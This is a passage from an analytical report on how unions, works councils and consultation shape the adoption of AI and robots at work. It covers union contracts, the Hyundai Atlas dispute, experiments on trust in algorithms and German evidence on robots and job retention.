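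Eighteen percent of all members reported three or more clauses, which is nearly half of those who reported any. Such contracts therefore seem somewhat more common than the study suggests when it describes them as quite rare. Coverage varied widely between unions. About 55 percent of members of the Service Employees International Union reported a clause, compared with 18 percent in the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union.

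Members with a clause reported a better understanding of how tracking tools affect their job (0.55 points higher on a five-point scale) and more meaningful input into technology (0.75 points higher). These differences are adjusted for demographics, sector and union. Across all members, 49 percent agreed that they understood the tools, but only 38 percent agreed that they had meaningful input, and 34 percent disagreed.

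The Washington Center for Equitable Growth does not treat these differences as causal. A member who attends meetings is more likely both to know the contract and to feel influential, whatever the contract contains. Clauses on notice, explanation, access and correction were all associated with a greater sense of influence, while limits on data collection were not. A ban on keystroke logging may protect a clerk well without involving her, so a survey of how influential people feel could miss some of the most useful clauses.

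Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, and so were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. The second difference may be partly because members who attended the sessions know what is in the contract.

### Screenwriters: defining the writer as human

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main issues. The contract that ended the strike states that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and other work that studios pay guild members to write. The contract did not ban any software.

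That definition stops studios from paying writers less by starting with an AI draft. Suppose a studio would pay $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the definition, it could generate a poor first draft with AI and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it. Because the AI draft does not count as an earlier script, the writer gets the full $100,000 and the draft does not reduce their credit. The studio must also disclose when material it gives a writer comes from AI, and it cannot require a writer to use an AI tool. A writer who wants to use one needs the studio's consent.

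The guild proposed a ban on using members' scripts to train AI, but the contract only preserves its right to argue that such training is unlawful or breaches the agreement. The studios first offered annual meetings about technology. The guild won meetings at least twice a year at which a company must discuss its current and planned use of generative AI, but these meetings give the guild no veto.

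The guild can take breaches to arbitration, which suits the rules on pay and credit because an arbitrator can compare what a writer received with what the contract required. Disclosure is harder to enforce, because a writer who gets an outline from a producer may never learn that software wrote it. The terms ran for less than three years, to 1 May 2026, which let the two sides revisit them as the technology changed but gave writers no lasting guarantee.

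TechEquity describes these terms together with those that actors won the same year, which include rules on consent for digital replicas. Actors can refuse to let a studio scan their faces, but a studio can ask a chatbot for a script without any particular writer's consent. The writers therefore had to make the chatbot's script less valuable to the studio.

### Dockworkers: banning some machines and staffing others

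The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Its members closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, then went back to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides settled the terms on automation separately in January 2025, and members ratified the contract the next month. It runs through September 2030.

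The union kept an existing ban on fully automated equipment, which the contract defines as equipment that works without human interaction. It also wanted to ban semi-automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves while a person supervises or finishes the lift, but it gave up that demand. Employers can introduce semi-automated машines, but they have to agree staffing and worker protections, and they must add union jobs when they add cranes. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers made a similar trade by accepting machinery in return for guarantees and a share of the savings.

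The staffing rule makes automation less profitable without forbidding it. If a new crane saves a port the pay of three workers but the port must employ one more to go with it, the port saves the pay of only two. It will still buy a crane that moves many more containers, but it has less reason to buy one whose main benefit is a smaller payroll. The rule therefore discourages what economists call "so-so automation", which displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. It could also keep people in jobs that add nothing, at the expense of shippers and their customers.

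Joint committees and then arbitrators handle disputes during the contract. These procedures work only if the union finds out what a port has installed. In June 2024 the union broke off national talks, saying that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour, in breach of the previous contract. Dockworkers can easily see a gate, but insurance clerks would find it harder to notice that an update had let their AI assistant approve small claims by itself. A similar ban in an insurance office would therefore need a right to inspect the software.

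Few other unions could win a contract like this one. A strike at the ports quickly stops much of the country's trade, and ships cannot easily go elsewhere when a whole coast is closed. If an insurer's claims staff went on strike, the company could send their work to another office or, increasingly, to the AI system itself.

### Hyundai: from refusal to a promise of information

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor unveiled Atlas, a humanoid robot built by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The company's Korean union replied that it would allow "not a single" humanoid robot on the production lines without a labour-management agreement, according to *Hyundai Motor union objects to deployment of humanoid robots* (Lokmat Times, 2026). By June the union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protections, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*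 (Lee, 2026).

Partial strikes began in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours in total. Industry sources quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales.

The settlement gives the union much less control over robots than it had demanded, and the announced terms include no union veto over Atlas. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technologies openly and to work with employees in responding to changes in the industry. The company will also hire 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines. The union accepted that robots and AI are essential to the company's competitiveness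 and survival.

Hyundai Motor union members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55 percent in favor, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) in the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제. The company agreed to raise monthly pay by 100,000 won (about $72), pay large bonuses and drop ten damages lawsuits against the union. The union put off its demand for a higher regular bonus until 2027.

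*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) presents Hyundai's deal with its union as a trade between the pace of factory change and job security. This may overstate the job security. The 500 production hires equal about 1.3 percent of the union's 39,638 members, and Hyundai could make them all while its workforce shrank through retirement.

It is also unclear how much of the strike was about robots. Lee calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed the deal, while 헤럴드경제 lists the points in dispute as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the rehiring of dismissed workers. The lost production is therefore a poor measure of what resistance to Atlas cost the company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) warned in January that the union could leave Hyundai behind Tesla, which has no company-wide union. But Hyundai had planned to start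 using Atlas in 2028 at its plant in Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. The newspaper also cites BMW as evidence that strong European unions accept humanoid robots, but BMW's trial took place in South Carolina.

The promise to share information will be difficult to enforce, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as open. The union's main remedy is probably to raise the matter again at the next negotiations and, if that fails, to strike again. It has more specific protection where Hyundai rebuilds a factory. Before work at the company's Ulsan complex, a joint Employment Stability Committee dealt with transfers, priority places at the electric-vehicle plant and a right to return after reconstruction, according to 헤럴드경제. The right to return is much easier for workers to check than whether management has shared enough information with the union.

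Pay could matter as much as the number of jobs. Financial News' *"Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay"... Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Discuss* (2026) reported that in July the company and union were discussing a switch from hourly wages to monthly salaries because workers feared losing overtime to robots.

### Consultation alongside bargaining

Besides strikes, Korean workers have labour-management councils. The law requires one in every workplace with at least 30 employees, with equal numbers of worker and employer representatives and a meeting every quarter. Employers must consult the council on new machinery and technology and on equipment for monitoring workers, but they need its agreement on only a few subjects, including the basic plan for training. The requirement also applies to non-union employers, whereas in the United States such a council could be illegal if an employer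 created and controlled it.

The Korean council resembles a German works council but has weaker rights, since management only has to consult it before introducing a machine or a monitoring system. That helps explain why Hyundai's union fought over robots in wage talks. Since March 2026, Korean law has also allowed labour disputes over business decisions that affect working conditions, which gives unions a stronger basis for contesting automation than American unions have.

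Joint consultation in Japan is largely voluntary. When employers, moderate unions and the government launched a national productivity campaign in 1955, they agreed that companies would try to transfer surplus workers instead of dismissing them, consult on how to raise productivity, and share the gains fairly among managers, workers and consumers. Large companies commonly discuss new equipment with a union that represents only their own employees, in regular meetings separate from pay bargaining. Because such a union depends on one employer's success, it has a strong reason to accept useful machines but finds it hard to refuse bad ones. The arrangement has traditionally offered much more to permanent employees of large companies than to temporary staff and workers at small suppliers.

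## Whether participation builds trust in new technology

Employers who consult workers about new machines usually hope workers will accept the machines more readily. Advocates often describe this acceptance as trust. TechEquity quotes Amanda Ballantyne, Jodi Forlizzi and Crystal Weise, who call workers' voices "a crucial resource for making innovative technologies trusted and effective". Researchers have tested whether participation makes technology more effective far more often than whether it makes workers trust it, and much of the evidence offered for trust measures something else.

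Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something that could harm you. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, similarly defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A clerk who lets the AI assistant suggest a synonym risks almost nothing, so she hardly needs to trust it. She needs to trust it more when she signs a payout it proposes, because she may get the blame for a mistake.

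She also has to trust her employer. Wrong answers from the assistant can harm her, but so can the insurer, by using the assistant's logs against her or cutting her job once the software works. Trust in the assistant can rise while trust in the insurer falls, because a clerk who finds the assistant excellent has more reason to rely on its answers and also more reason to worry about what the insurer will do next.

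Surveys often ask about acceptance, use or satisfaction instead, and a clerk could score highly on any of them without trusting anybody:

| What the survey measures | Why a clerk might score highly without trust |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of the software | She thinks objecting is pointless |
| Use of the software | Her supervisor requires it |
| Following the software's advice | She has no time to check it |
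| Job satisfaction | She likes her pay and her colleagues |

Workers who trust a technology more do not always use it more. A preliminary paper by Domadenik Muren and Končan, *AI on the Workplace*, used data from seven countries to examine who used AI at firms that had adopted it. Workers' trust in AI had no statistically significant relationship with use in any country, while training was associated with more use in all seven. The analysis also adjusted for other attitudes to AI, which may have absorbed some of the effect of trust. But many employees use the software their employer gives them whether or not they trust it.

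### When trust is deserved

More trust is useful only if the tool and the employer deserve it. Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to check a payout proposed by the assistant, and 100 minutes to correct a wrong one after it has been sent. If the assistant is wrong on 5 percent of claims, skipping the check saves 10 minutes per claim and adds an average of 5 minutes of corrections. If it is wrong on 20 percent, skipping the check still saves 10 minutes but adds an average of 20. A workshop that persuaded clerks to stop checking would help the office in the first case and harm it in the second.

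Engineers who study automation call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, a usage that John Lee and Katrina See set out in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Too much trust can lead to mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task designed to be beyond GPT-4, then a leading AI model. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Today's models can do much more, but users still have to judge their limits.

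The same applies to employers. If the insurer intends to use the clerks' corrections to replace them, a process that makes the clerks more trusting benefits the insurer at their expense. Good participation should therefore sometimes reduce trust. Clerks who test the assistant and find that it misreads handwritten medical notes should rely on it less for those notes, but a study that counted every rise in trust as a success would count this drop as a failure.

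Participation might build trust by giving workers some control over the tool, by making the decision seem fair, or by protecting them from harm. The kinds of evidence for these three mechanisms are very different.

### Control over the answers

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on control. Participants forecast how well high-school students had done on a standardised mathematics test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

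In a second study, the amount of control participants had over the model made little difference to whether they chose it. About 70 percent chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by 2, 5 or 10 points, compared with 47 percent of those who could not adjust them. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because they used the model more and its forecasts were better than their own.

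This is good evidence that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can override it a little. An insurer could apply this finding by letting clerks change a proposed payout within limits. But the participants had no say in which model the researchers built or how much they were allowed to adjust its output, and nobody's job was at stake. The result for 2-point adjustments is also slightly worrying, because it suggests an employer could win a good deal of cooperation by giving up almost no power.

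Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova came closer to studying participation in design in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), where some online participants helped decide how to build the model. Participants who chose the training algorithm became more willing to use the resulting model, but those who chose what information it used did not. Letting people both shape the model and adjust its forecasts worked no better than either alone. The researchers mostly confirmed the earlier finding about adjustments, though they also reported difficulties in reproducing it.

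Kohei Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021) reports a field experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine company, where workers decide which products to stock. They were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when it incorporated their own sales forecasts.

The workers may have trusted the algorithm more because they had contributed to it. But including a worker's forecast also brings the advice closer to what she already believes. If she expects to sell 60 bottles and the algorithm alone predicts 40, following it means changing her forecast by 20 bottles. Following the average of the two, 50, means changing it by only 10. She could follow the advice more often without trusting it any more. Either way, the company would benefit from including workers' forecasts if workers know things about their machines that the sales data leave out.

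### A fair hearing

People also judge decisions by how they were made. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experiment in which the experimenter set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their views before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had not spoken did.

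That fits the sewing groups studied by Wu and Paluck, where voicing opinions on any subject was associated with higher output. How a decision is made seems to matter most when people dislike the result. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found this pattern in their review of 45 samples, *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996). A fair hearing might therefore matter most to clerks who stand to lose from the assistant.

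Workers can judge a procedure fair without being willing to rely on its outcome. A clerk at an insurer might think the company consulted everyone properly and still check every payout, because she can't learn the software's error rate from a good meeting. Fair procedure is more relevant to trust in the employer, since how a manager handles one decision is some evidence of how she will handle the next.

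### Protection from harm

Trust involves exposure to harm, so workers may rely on a tool more if relying on it cannot hurt them. An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows how much this can matter even when the possible harm is small. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online platform Upwork to categorise blurred images. After each choice, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. The job paid $10, and a personnel specialist's scores influenced who would get a second job at twice the pay.

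The specialist saw only how accurate the workers were for a randomly chosen third of them. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
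| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The AI was right 85 percent of the time, more often than any worker unaided, so workers in both groups would have done better on average by always following it. Visibility made them follow it less often. With visibility, they also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

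Almog explains the result with a simple decision rule. Suppose the AI and the worker disagree. If the AI is right with probability κ, she should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer, *p*, is no higher than κ. If she expects a penalty for visible reliance, worth λ in units of accuracy, she switches only when

*p* ≤ κ − λ.

If κ is 85 percent and λ is 10 points, a worker who is 80 percent sure of her answer keeps it, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

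The groups used the same AI, so they probably considered it equally reliable, but the risk to their reputation differed. Reliance on a tool therefore reflects how people expect observers to react as well as what they think of the tool. Almog did not ask the workers about trust, and none of them had a say in the system.

Reassurance did not change how workers behaved. Half of those whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their strong track records, and they behaved like the other half. Many said the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less. Their fear of being judged for using AI was reasonable. When Almog paid returning workers to pick out colleagues who would perform well, they marked down a profile slightly more for three extra uses of the AI than for one wrong answer.

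An employer that wants people to use AI well might therefore do better to limit what supervisors see than to tell workers not to worry. Deutsche Telekom lets managers see performance figures only for groups of at least five, which would have a similar effect to Almog's private condition. But Almog imposed that condition without consulting anyone. Participation may matter mainly because workers with some power can obtain such a rule and stop the employer from dropping it.

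Workers also worry less about their reputation than about losing their jobs. The soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot changed their advice for a month's pay, but there is no comparable experiment in which an employer guarantees jobs and then measures how much workers trust an AI system.

### Surveys of consultation

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran its first surveys of employers and workers about AI in early 2022. They covered more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main report, *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), found that many workers trusted their employers on the introduction of AI, but that there was room for improvement. Consultation and training were both associated with better outcomes for workers.

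Cazes likewise interprets the surveys as suggesting that consultation improves performance and working conditions. But one OECD summary overstates the evidence when it says that adopting AI "tends to result in better outcomes for workers" if employers consult workers' representatives. The surveys collected answers at only one point in time, so they can't show that consultation came before the better outcomes or caused them.

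Domadenik Muren and Končan's paper covers more than 5,700 workers in eight countries, but 5,334 of them come from the same OECD survey and the rest from a 2023 Slovenian survey. The main results tables cover only the seven countries in the OECD survey, so they are not independent confirmation. The paper looks at performance, enjoyment, health and the fairness of management, but does not measure whether consultation increased trust.

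The paper concludes that AI's benefits are notably stronger where workers take part in decisions, but its estimates give this little support. If consultation made AI work better for the people using it, the link between consultation and good reports should be stronger among AI users than among other workers. The link with performance was stronger in Austria and Germany, but only at the loose 10 percent level of significance. The link with the fairness of management, the measure closest to trust in the employer, was not significantly stronger in any country and was weaker in the United States.

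Consultation was more clearly associated with optimism about AI among people who did not use it. In five of the seven countries, non-users whose employers consulted workers were more likely to report that AI had a positive effect on performance. Consultation may have informed them well, but people who like their employer may also be more hopeful about anything it introduces and more likely to remember being consulted.

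The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Its December paper, *The employment impact of AI*, reports that workers still worry substantially about job security, although most employers expect no AI-related cuts in the near future. Distrust may explain some of that difference. Workers may also be looking further ahead than their employers, in which case a promise about the next year or two would not reassure them much.

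### How much say American workers want

The largest American source is Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a survey of 18,429 working adults in January and February 2025. Respondents reported how much influence they had, alone or with their co-workers, over pay, working conditions and new technology, and how much they should have. Researchers call the difference a voice gap. Among employees, 55 percent said they had less influence over new technology than they should, compared with 69 percent for pay and 48 percent for working conditions.

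Most employees do not demand control over technology, but many want more influence than they have. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that 29 percent wanted a lot of influence and 42 percent wanted some, while 12 percent had a lot and 25 percent had some. Employees were more likely to have less influence than they wanted if their employer used technology to monitor their work heavily (61 percent) than if it did not monitor them (45 percent). Being watched may make the technology seem more dangerous, as in Almog's experiment, though monitored jobs also differ in other ways.

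Of employees with a lot of influence over technology, 58 percent were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24 percent of those with none. Gallup suggests that involving employees could strengthen satisfaction. The study's other figures suggest that much of the difference has little to do with technology:

| Subject | Highly satisfied, with the influence they want | Highly satisfied, with less than they want | Difference |
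|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 48% | 31% | 17 points |
| New technology | 46% | 28% | 18 points |
| Working conditions | 47% | 25% | 22 points |

The differences are similar for all three subjects, perhaps because people value having influence over all of them, or because people who are unhappy at work complain about everything. Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of trust in the software used at work.

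### Why union members report larger gaps

Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026), in *The Worker Voice Gap*, found that workers with a union perceived more influence over pay than other workers did, but reported larger gaps between the say they wanted and the say they had over working conditions and new technology. If representation built trust simply by satisfying the wish for a say, these gaps should have been smaller for workers with a union. Some of the gap among unionised workers came from a greater desire for input, and Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan suggest that experience of a union may raise people's expectations.

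The gap between the influence workers want and the influence they have can therefore grow even as their influence grows. Suppose a non-union clerk has no influence over the assistant and wants a little, while a union clerk has a little and wants a lot. On a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot), the gap is 1 for the non-union clerk and 2 for the union clerk, so the union clerk looks worse off despite having more influence.

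Raised expectations are a plausible explanation for some of the gap, but not all of it. Workers who have seen a contract change their pay can more easily imagine one that changes the software they use. Workers may also form unions because management ignores them. Voice gaps were largest in government, education, health care and social services, and American unions are strong in several of these sectors. American law may also contribute, because employers must bargain over wages but have no settled duty to bargain over automation.

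Workers can also want more say without being distrustful. Union members may know more about what an employer can do with monitoring data, and so have better reasons to want a clause about it. If an insurer sets up a committee on AI and its clerks ask for more influence a year later, that alone does not show that the committee has failed.

### Consultation that changes nothing

Trust may cause consultation as well as result from it. A manager who trusts her staff is more likely to ask what they think, and staff who trust her are more likely to answer. Outside events can also change attitudes. In the German survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, acceptance of AI rose over a year in which works councils' involvement did not change significantly.

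Token consultation, in which the employer asks for views after it has decided, could reduce trust. Employees can compare what they said with what happened, and they remember this when they are next consulted. The students who felt better after speaking too late to affect the decision are weak evidence against this, because they took part in a single session and never had to work for the experimenter again.

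Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel found in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012) that employees who thought their managers had no intention of considering their views spoke up less, and that speaking up less was associated with more conflict among colleagues. The study was a survey, so the conflict may have come first. Still, it suggests that consulting employees only for show can deprive the employer of information.

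With AI, employers can easily hold a token consultation by accident. Cazes points out that they may introduce AI through updates to existing software, which nobody treats as new technology requiring consultation. Suppose the insurer consults its clerks in spring about a tool that drafts letters, and an autumn update lets it approve small payouts. Even if the consultation was sincere, the clerks will reasonably feel that the insurer asked them about the wrong thing.

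### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned employees to take part in choosing or designing an AI system at their own workplace and then measured their trust in it. Cheng and Chouldechova randomly assigned people a role in designing a model, but the participants were online volunteers and the outcome was whether they used the model.

Some researchers have involved people in designing real systems without a comparison group. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients each built a model of how they thought the charity should allocate donations, and the algorithm combined the models' votes. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that the process became fairer.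 But the study can't show how participants would have viewed an equally good algorithm designed by experts alone. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, held workshops with 15 designers of digital products on how they weigh up AI tools at work. Such workshops can reveal what worries people, but not whether taking part makes them more trusting.

*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), by Lester Coch and John French, describes the closest workplace experiment, in which a pyjama factory in Virginia changed its working methods. In a group that had no part in planning the change, output stayed low, workers filed grievances and 17 percent quit within 40 days. Two groups whose members all helped to plan their new jobs soon produced more than before, and nobody in them quit. The groups were tiny, did different jobs and were not randomly chosen. French and two colleagues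 later ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, and reported in 1960 that participation had made no difference to output. Neither experiment measured trust directly.

An employer could fill the gap at modest cost. The insurer could let clerks in randomly chosen offices write the rules for the assistant, then record how often clerks in every office accept a proposed payout without checking it. It could also include some wrong proposals in a training exercise. If participation produced well-founded trust, clerks in the participating offices would accept more of the correct proposals without accepting more of the wrong ones. Trust in the insurer would need a separate test, such as whether clerks admit how much time the assistant saves them when they could lose their jobs as a result.

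## Whether participation reduces job losses from automation

An insurer's clerks have good reason to distrust an AI assistant that could eliminate their jobs, no matter how carefully the insurer consults them. The best evidence on whether giving workers a say protects their jobs comes from German factories that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Existing workers there were more likely to stay at their plant if it had a works council, but plants with councils also hired fewer new people.

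### Making the employer count the cost

A firm deciding whether to buy a machine has little reason to consider what a displaced worker loses, such as months of pay and the value of skills that no other employer wants. Suppose these losses come to 20, and a works council can make the firm compensate the worker for half of them. The saving in the table is net of the machine's cost.

| Machine's saving | Firm's gain if it bears none of the worker's loss | Firm's gain if it bears half | Gain to firm and worker together |
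|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Without the council, the firm buys all three machines, although each costs the worker 20. With the council, it still buys the machines that save 30 and 15, but not the one that saves 5. The machine that saves 15 causes a net loss, because the worker loses more than the firm saves, but the firm would reject it only if it had to bear more than three quarters of the worker's loss.

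The machine that saves 5 is an example of so-so automation, a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their framework, a machine reduces the demand for labour by taking over tasks, but it also cuts costs, so the firm can sell more and needs people for the remaining tasks. A so-so machine may displace as many workers as one that saves more, but its savings are too small to create much other work.

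Hold-up can be beneficial when it stops firms from buying new technology, because it can spare workers the losses of being displaced. Economists usually treat these lost purchases as a cost of worker power. Findeisen and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi in which governments should slow automation because displaced workers can't borrow enough to support themselves while unemployed.

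The firm can bear its half by paying the worker 10 in compensation. If the council instead imposes the same cost through delay, nobody receives the 10, and even the machine that saves 30 would bring no joint gain.

If the argument is right, firms with councils should buy fewer machines that are barely worth the money, lose fewer workers when they automate, and get larger productivity gains from the machines they do buy.

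### First robots in German plants

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker used an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which in 2019 asked about robot use since 2014. They linked it to social security records showing each person's workplace and daily wage. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before it got its first robot, which excluded specialists hired to run the robots.

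For each worker at a plant that bought robots, the economists looked for a similar worker at a plant that had never used them. The two workers matched on sex, nationality (German or not), full-time or part-time contract, broad occupation, industry, and whether their plant had a works council. They also had similar wages and experience and worked at plants of similar size. The matched sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants and covered the four years before the year the first robot arrived and the three years after it.

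The estimate, called a triple difference, subtracts one difference-in-differences from another:

effect of councils = (change at robot plants − change at other plants, with councils) − (change at robot plants − change at other plants, without councils)

On average, German plants with works councils are larger and more productive and pay more than plants without them. The triple difference therefore first compares robot-using plants that have councils with other plants that have councils, and robot-using plants without councils with other plants without councils.

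The comparison can still mislead if plants with councils tended to buy robots when business was good and plants without councils bought them when in trouble. The economists checked for this by allowing for plant size and for investment in property and computers made at the same time. Allowing for size changed little. Allowing for either kind of investment made the effect on retention slower to appear and larger, but also less precise.

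### Who kept their jobs

After three years, about 12 percent of the production workers had left their original plant. At plants with councils, workers exposed to robots were around 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than their counterparts at plants without robots, which corresponds to about 15 more days a year at the original plant. Robots did not raise retention at plants without councils.

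Robots did not lead to mass job losses at plants with or without councils. After three years, the chance of having a job anywhere had fallen by up to 1 percentage point for workers at plants without councils and had not changed for those at plants with them. But this was a mild test, because first-time buyers had an average of only 3.5 robots each in 2018, while an AI assistant could change the work of all 100 clerks in a claims office within a month.

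Councils raised retention during automation only where labour was plentiful. Findeisen and colleagues ranked plants by the number of vacancies per job seeker in the occupations they employed. In the quarter of plants with the most available labour, councils clearly raised retention when robots were introduced, while in the rest, retention was similar with or without a council. The contrast was weaker when the economists split the plants into halves. A manager who can't find replacements already wants to keep her workers, so a council adds little. If AI reduced demand for clerks at every insurer at once, displaced clerks would be plentiful, and a council might matter more.

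Councils raised the chance of staying by about the same amount for younger and older workers, but older workers needed the protection more, because younger workers who left soon found other jobs. At plants without councils, workers aged 55 and over became about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job three years after the robots arrived. Councils raised older workers' employment by about 2 percentage points. The economists counted anyone who worked for at least one day in the year as employed, which misses some unemployment, but they found a similar pattern when they counted days worked.

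Councils had no effect on production workers' wages overall, but they protected the pay of people in simple, routine manual jobs. After robots arrived, those workers' wages fell at plants without councils and held roughly steady at plants with them, a difference of about 3.5 percent. Councils may have achieved this by contesting the pay grades employers assigned. The estimate covers only people who stayed at the plant. In a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils also limited the earnings gains of non-production workers, so some of the protection may have come at those workers' expense.

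All these results are probably less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The economists calculated the margins as if each matched pair of workers were a separate piece of evidence, but workers at the same plant share its robots, council, managers and order book. The survey included 215 plants that were buying robots for the first time, and 43 percent of them had a council, so the central comparison depends on roughly ninety plants with both robots and a council.

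Retention also reflects every kind of departure, so it could rise because fewer people resigned. Finland's law on worker representatives, by contrast, reduced dismissals without changing resignations.

### Training, robots and productivity

The economists compared first-time robot buyers with and without councils to find out how councils might have protected jobs. They adjusted for industry, plant size, age and the share of highly qualified staff. They call these comparisons descriptive and do not claim that councils caused the differences. The table shows how far plants with councils were above or below those without, with standard errors in parentheses and statistically significant differences in bold.

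| Outcome | Before the first robot | Around the purchase | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in training (points) | 4.9 (5.9) | **14.5 (5.4)** | 7.0 (5.5) |
| Value added per worker (log points) | 0.114 (0.155) | 0.151 (0.103) | **0.261 (0.089)** |
| New hires in the first half of the year | −3.4 (2.3) | **−7.2 (2.5)** | −3.7 (3.1) |

Training rose sharply at plants with councils when the robots arrived, for workers in both simple and skilled jobs. Before adoption, about 18 percent of workers in simple jobs received training in a given year, and around the time of the purchase the gap between plants with and without councils reached 15 percentage points. Freeman and Lazear had predicted something similar, because workers who expect to stay have more reason to learn skills that only their employer values.

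Plants with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils. Findeisen and colleagues treat fenced robots as higher quality, since they tend to be large, versatile and productive. Plants with councils also seemed to have fewer robots costing less than €50,000, which are more often designed to work beside people, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that councils discourage so-so automation. But councils worried about accidents might also prefer fences, whatever the quality of the robots.

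The productivity figures seem to support the same idea. Value added per worker was about 12 percent higher at plants with councils for the first gap (0.114 log points) and about 30 percent higher for the second (0.261). The second gap is clearly different from zero, but that does not show that the gap grew.

The growth is 0.261 − 0.114 = 0.147. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the growth would be √(0.155² + 0.089²), or about 0.18, which is larger than the growth. The estimates come from largely the same plants, so they are probably positively correlated, which would make the standard error smaller. But the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for the growth to be significant at the 5 percent level, and Findeisen and colleagues don't report a test of the growth. The rise in training would be significant with a correlation of only about 0.63, which is more plausible.

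It is also unclear whether the gap widened because robots worked especially well at plants with councils or because productivity fell at plants without them. Across all the robot buyers, average log value added per worker fell slightly, from 10.97 before adoption to 10.93 afterwards.

It is also unclear from the study whether councils stop firms from buying machines that are barely worth buying. Findeisen and colleagues conclude that councils do not hinder adoption, but they estimate that plants with councils were 0.4 percentage points less likely to buy a first robot, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about three quarters in that chance to an increase of about a quarter. Some reduction would be expected if councils make firms take displaced workers' losses into account.

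### The people who were never hired

An employer can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. If 7 percent of the insurer's hundred clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, about 80 will remain after three years. No clerk has lost a job, but some people the insurer would otherwise have hired now work elsewhere or not at all. These people are hard to identify and had no vote in the works council election.

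Something like this may have happened at the German plants. Around the time of the first robot, plants with councils made about 7 fewer hires in half a year than similar plants without them. The average plant made 14 hires in that time. Plants with councils had also hired somewhat fewer people before then, but that earlier gap was not statistically significant. Findeisen and colleagues found no difference in total employment and concluded that councils led plants to rely more on existing workers without hindering growth. However, the employment comparison adjusts for ten categories of plant size, which makes it unlikely to show a difference.

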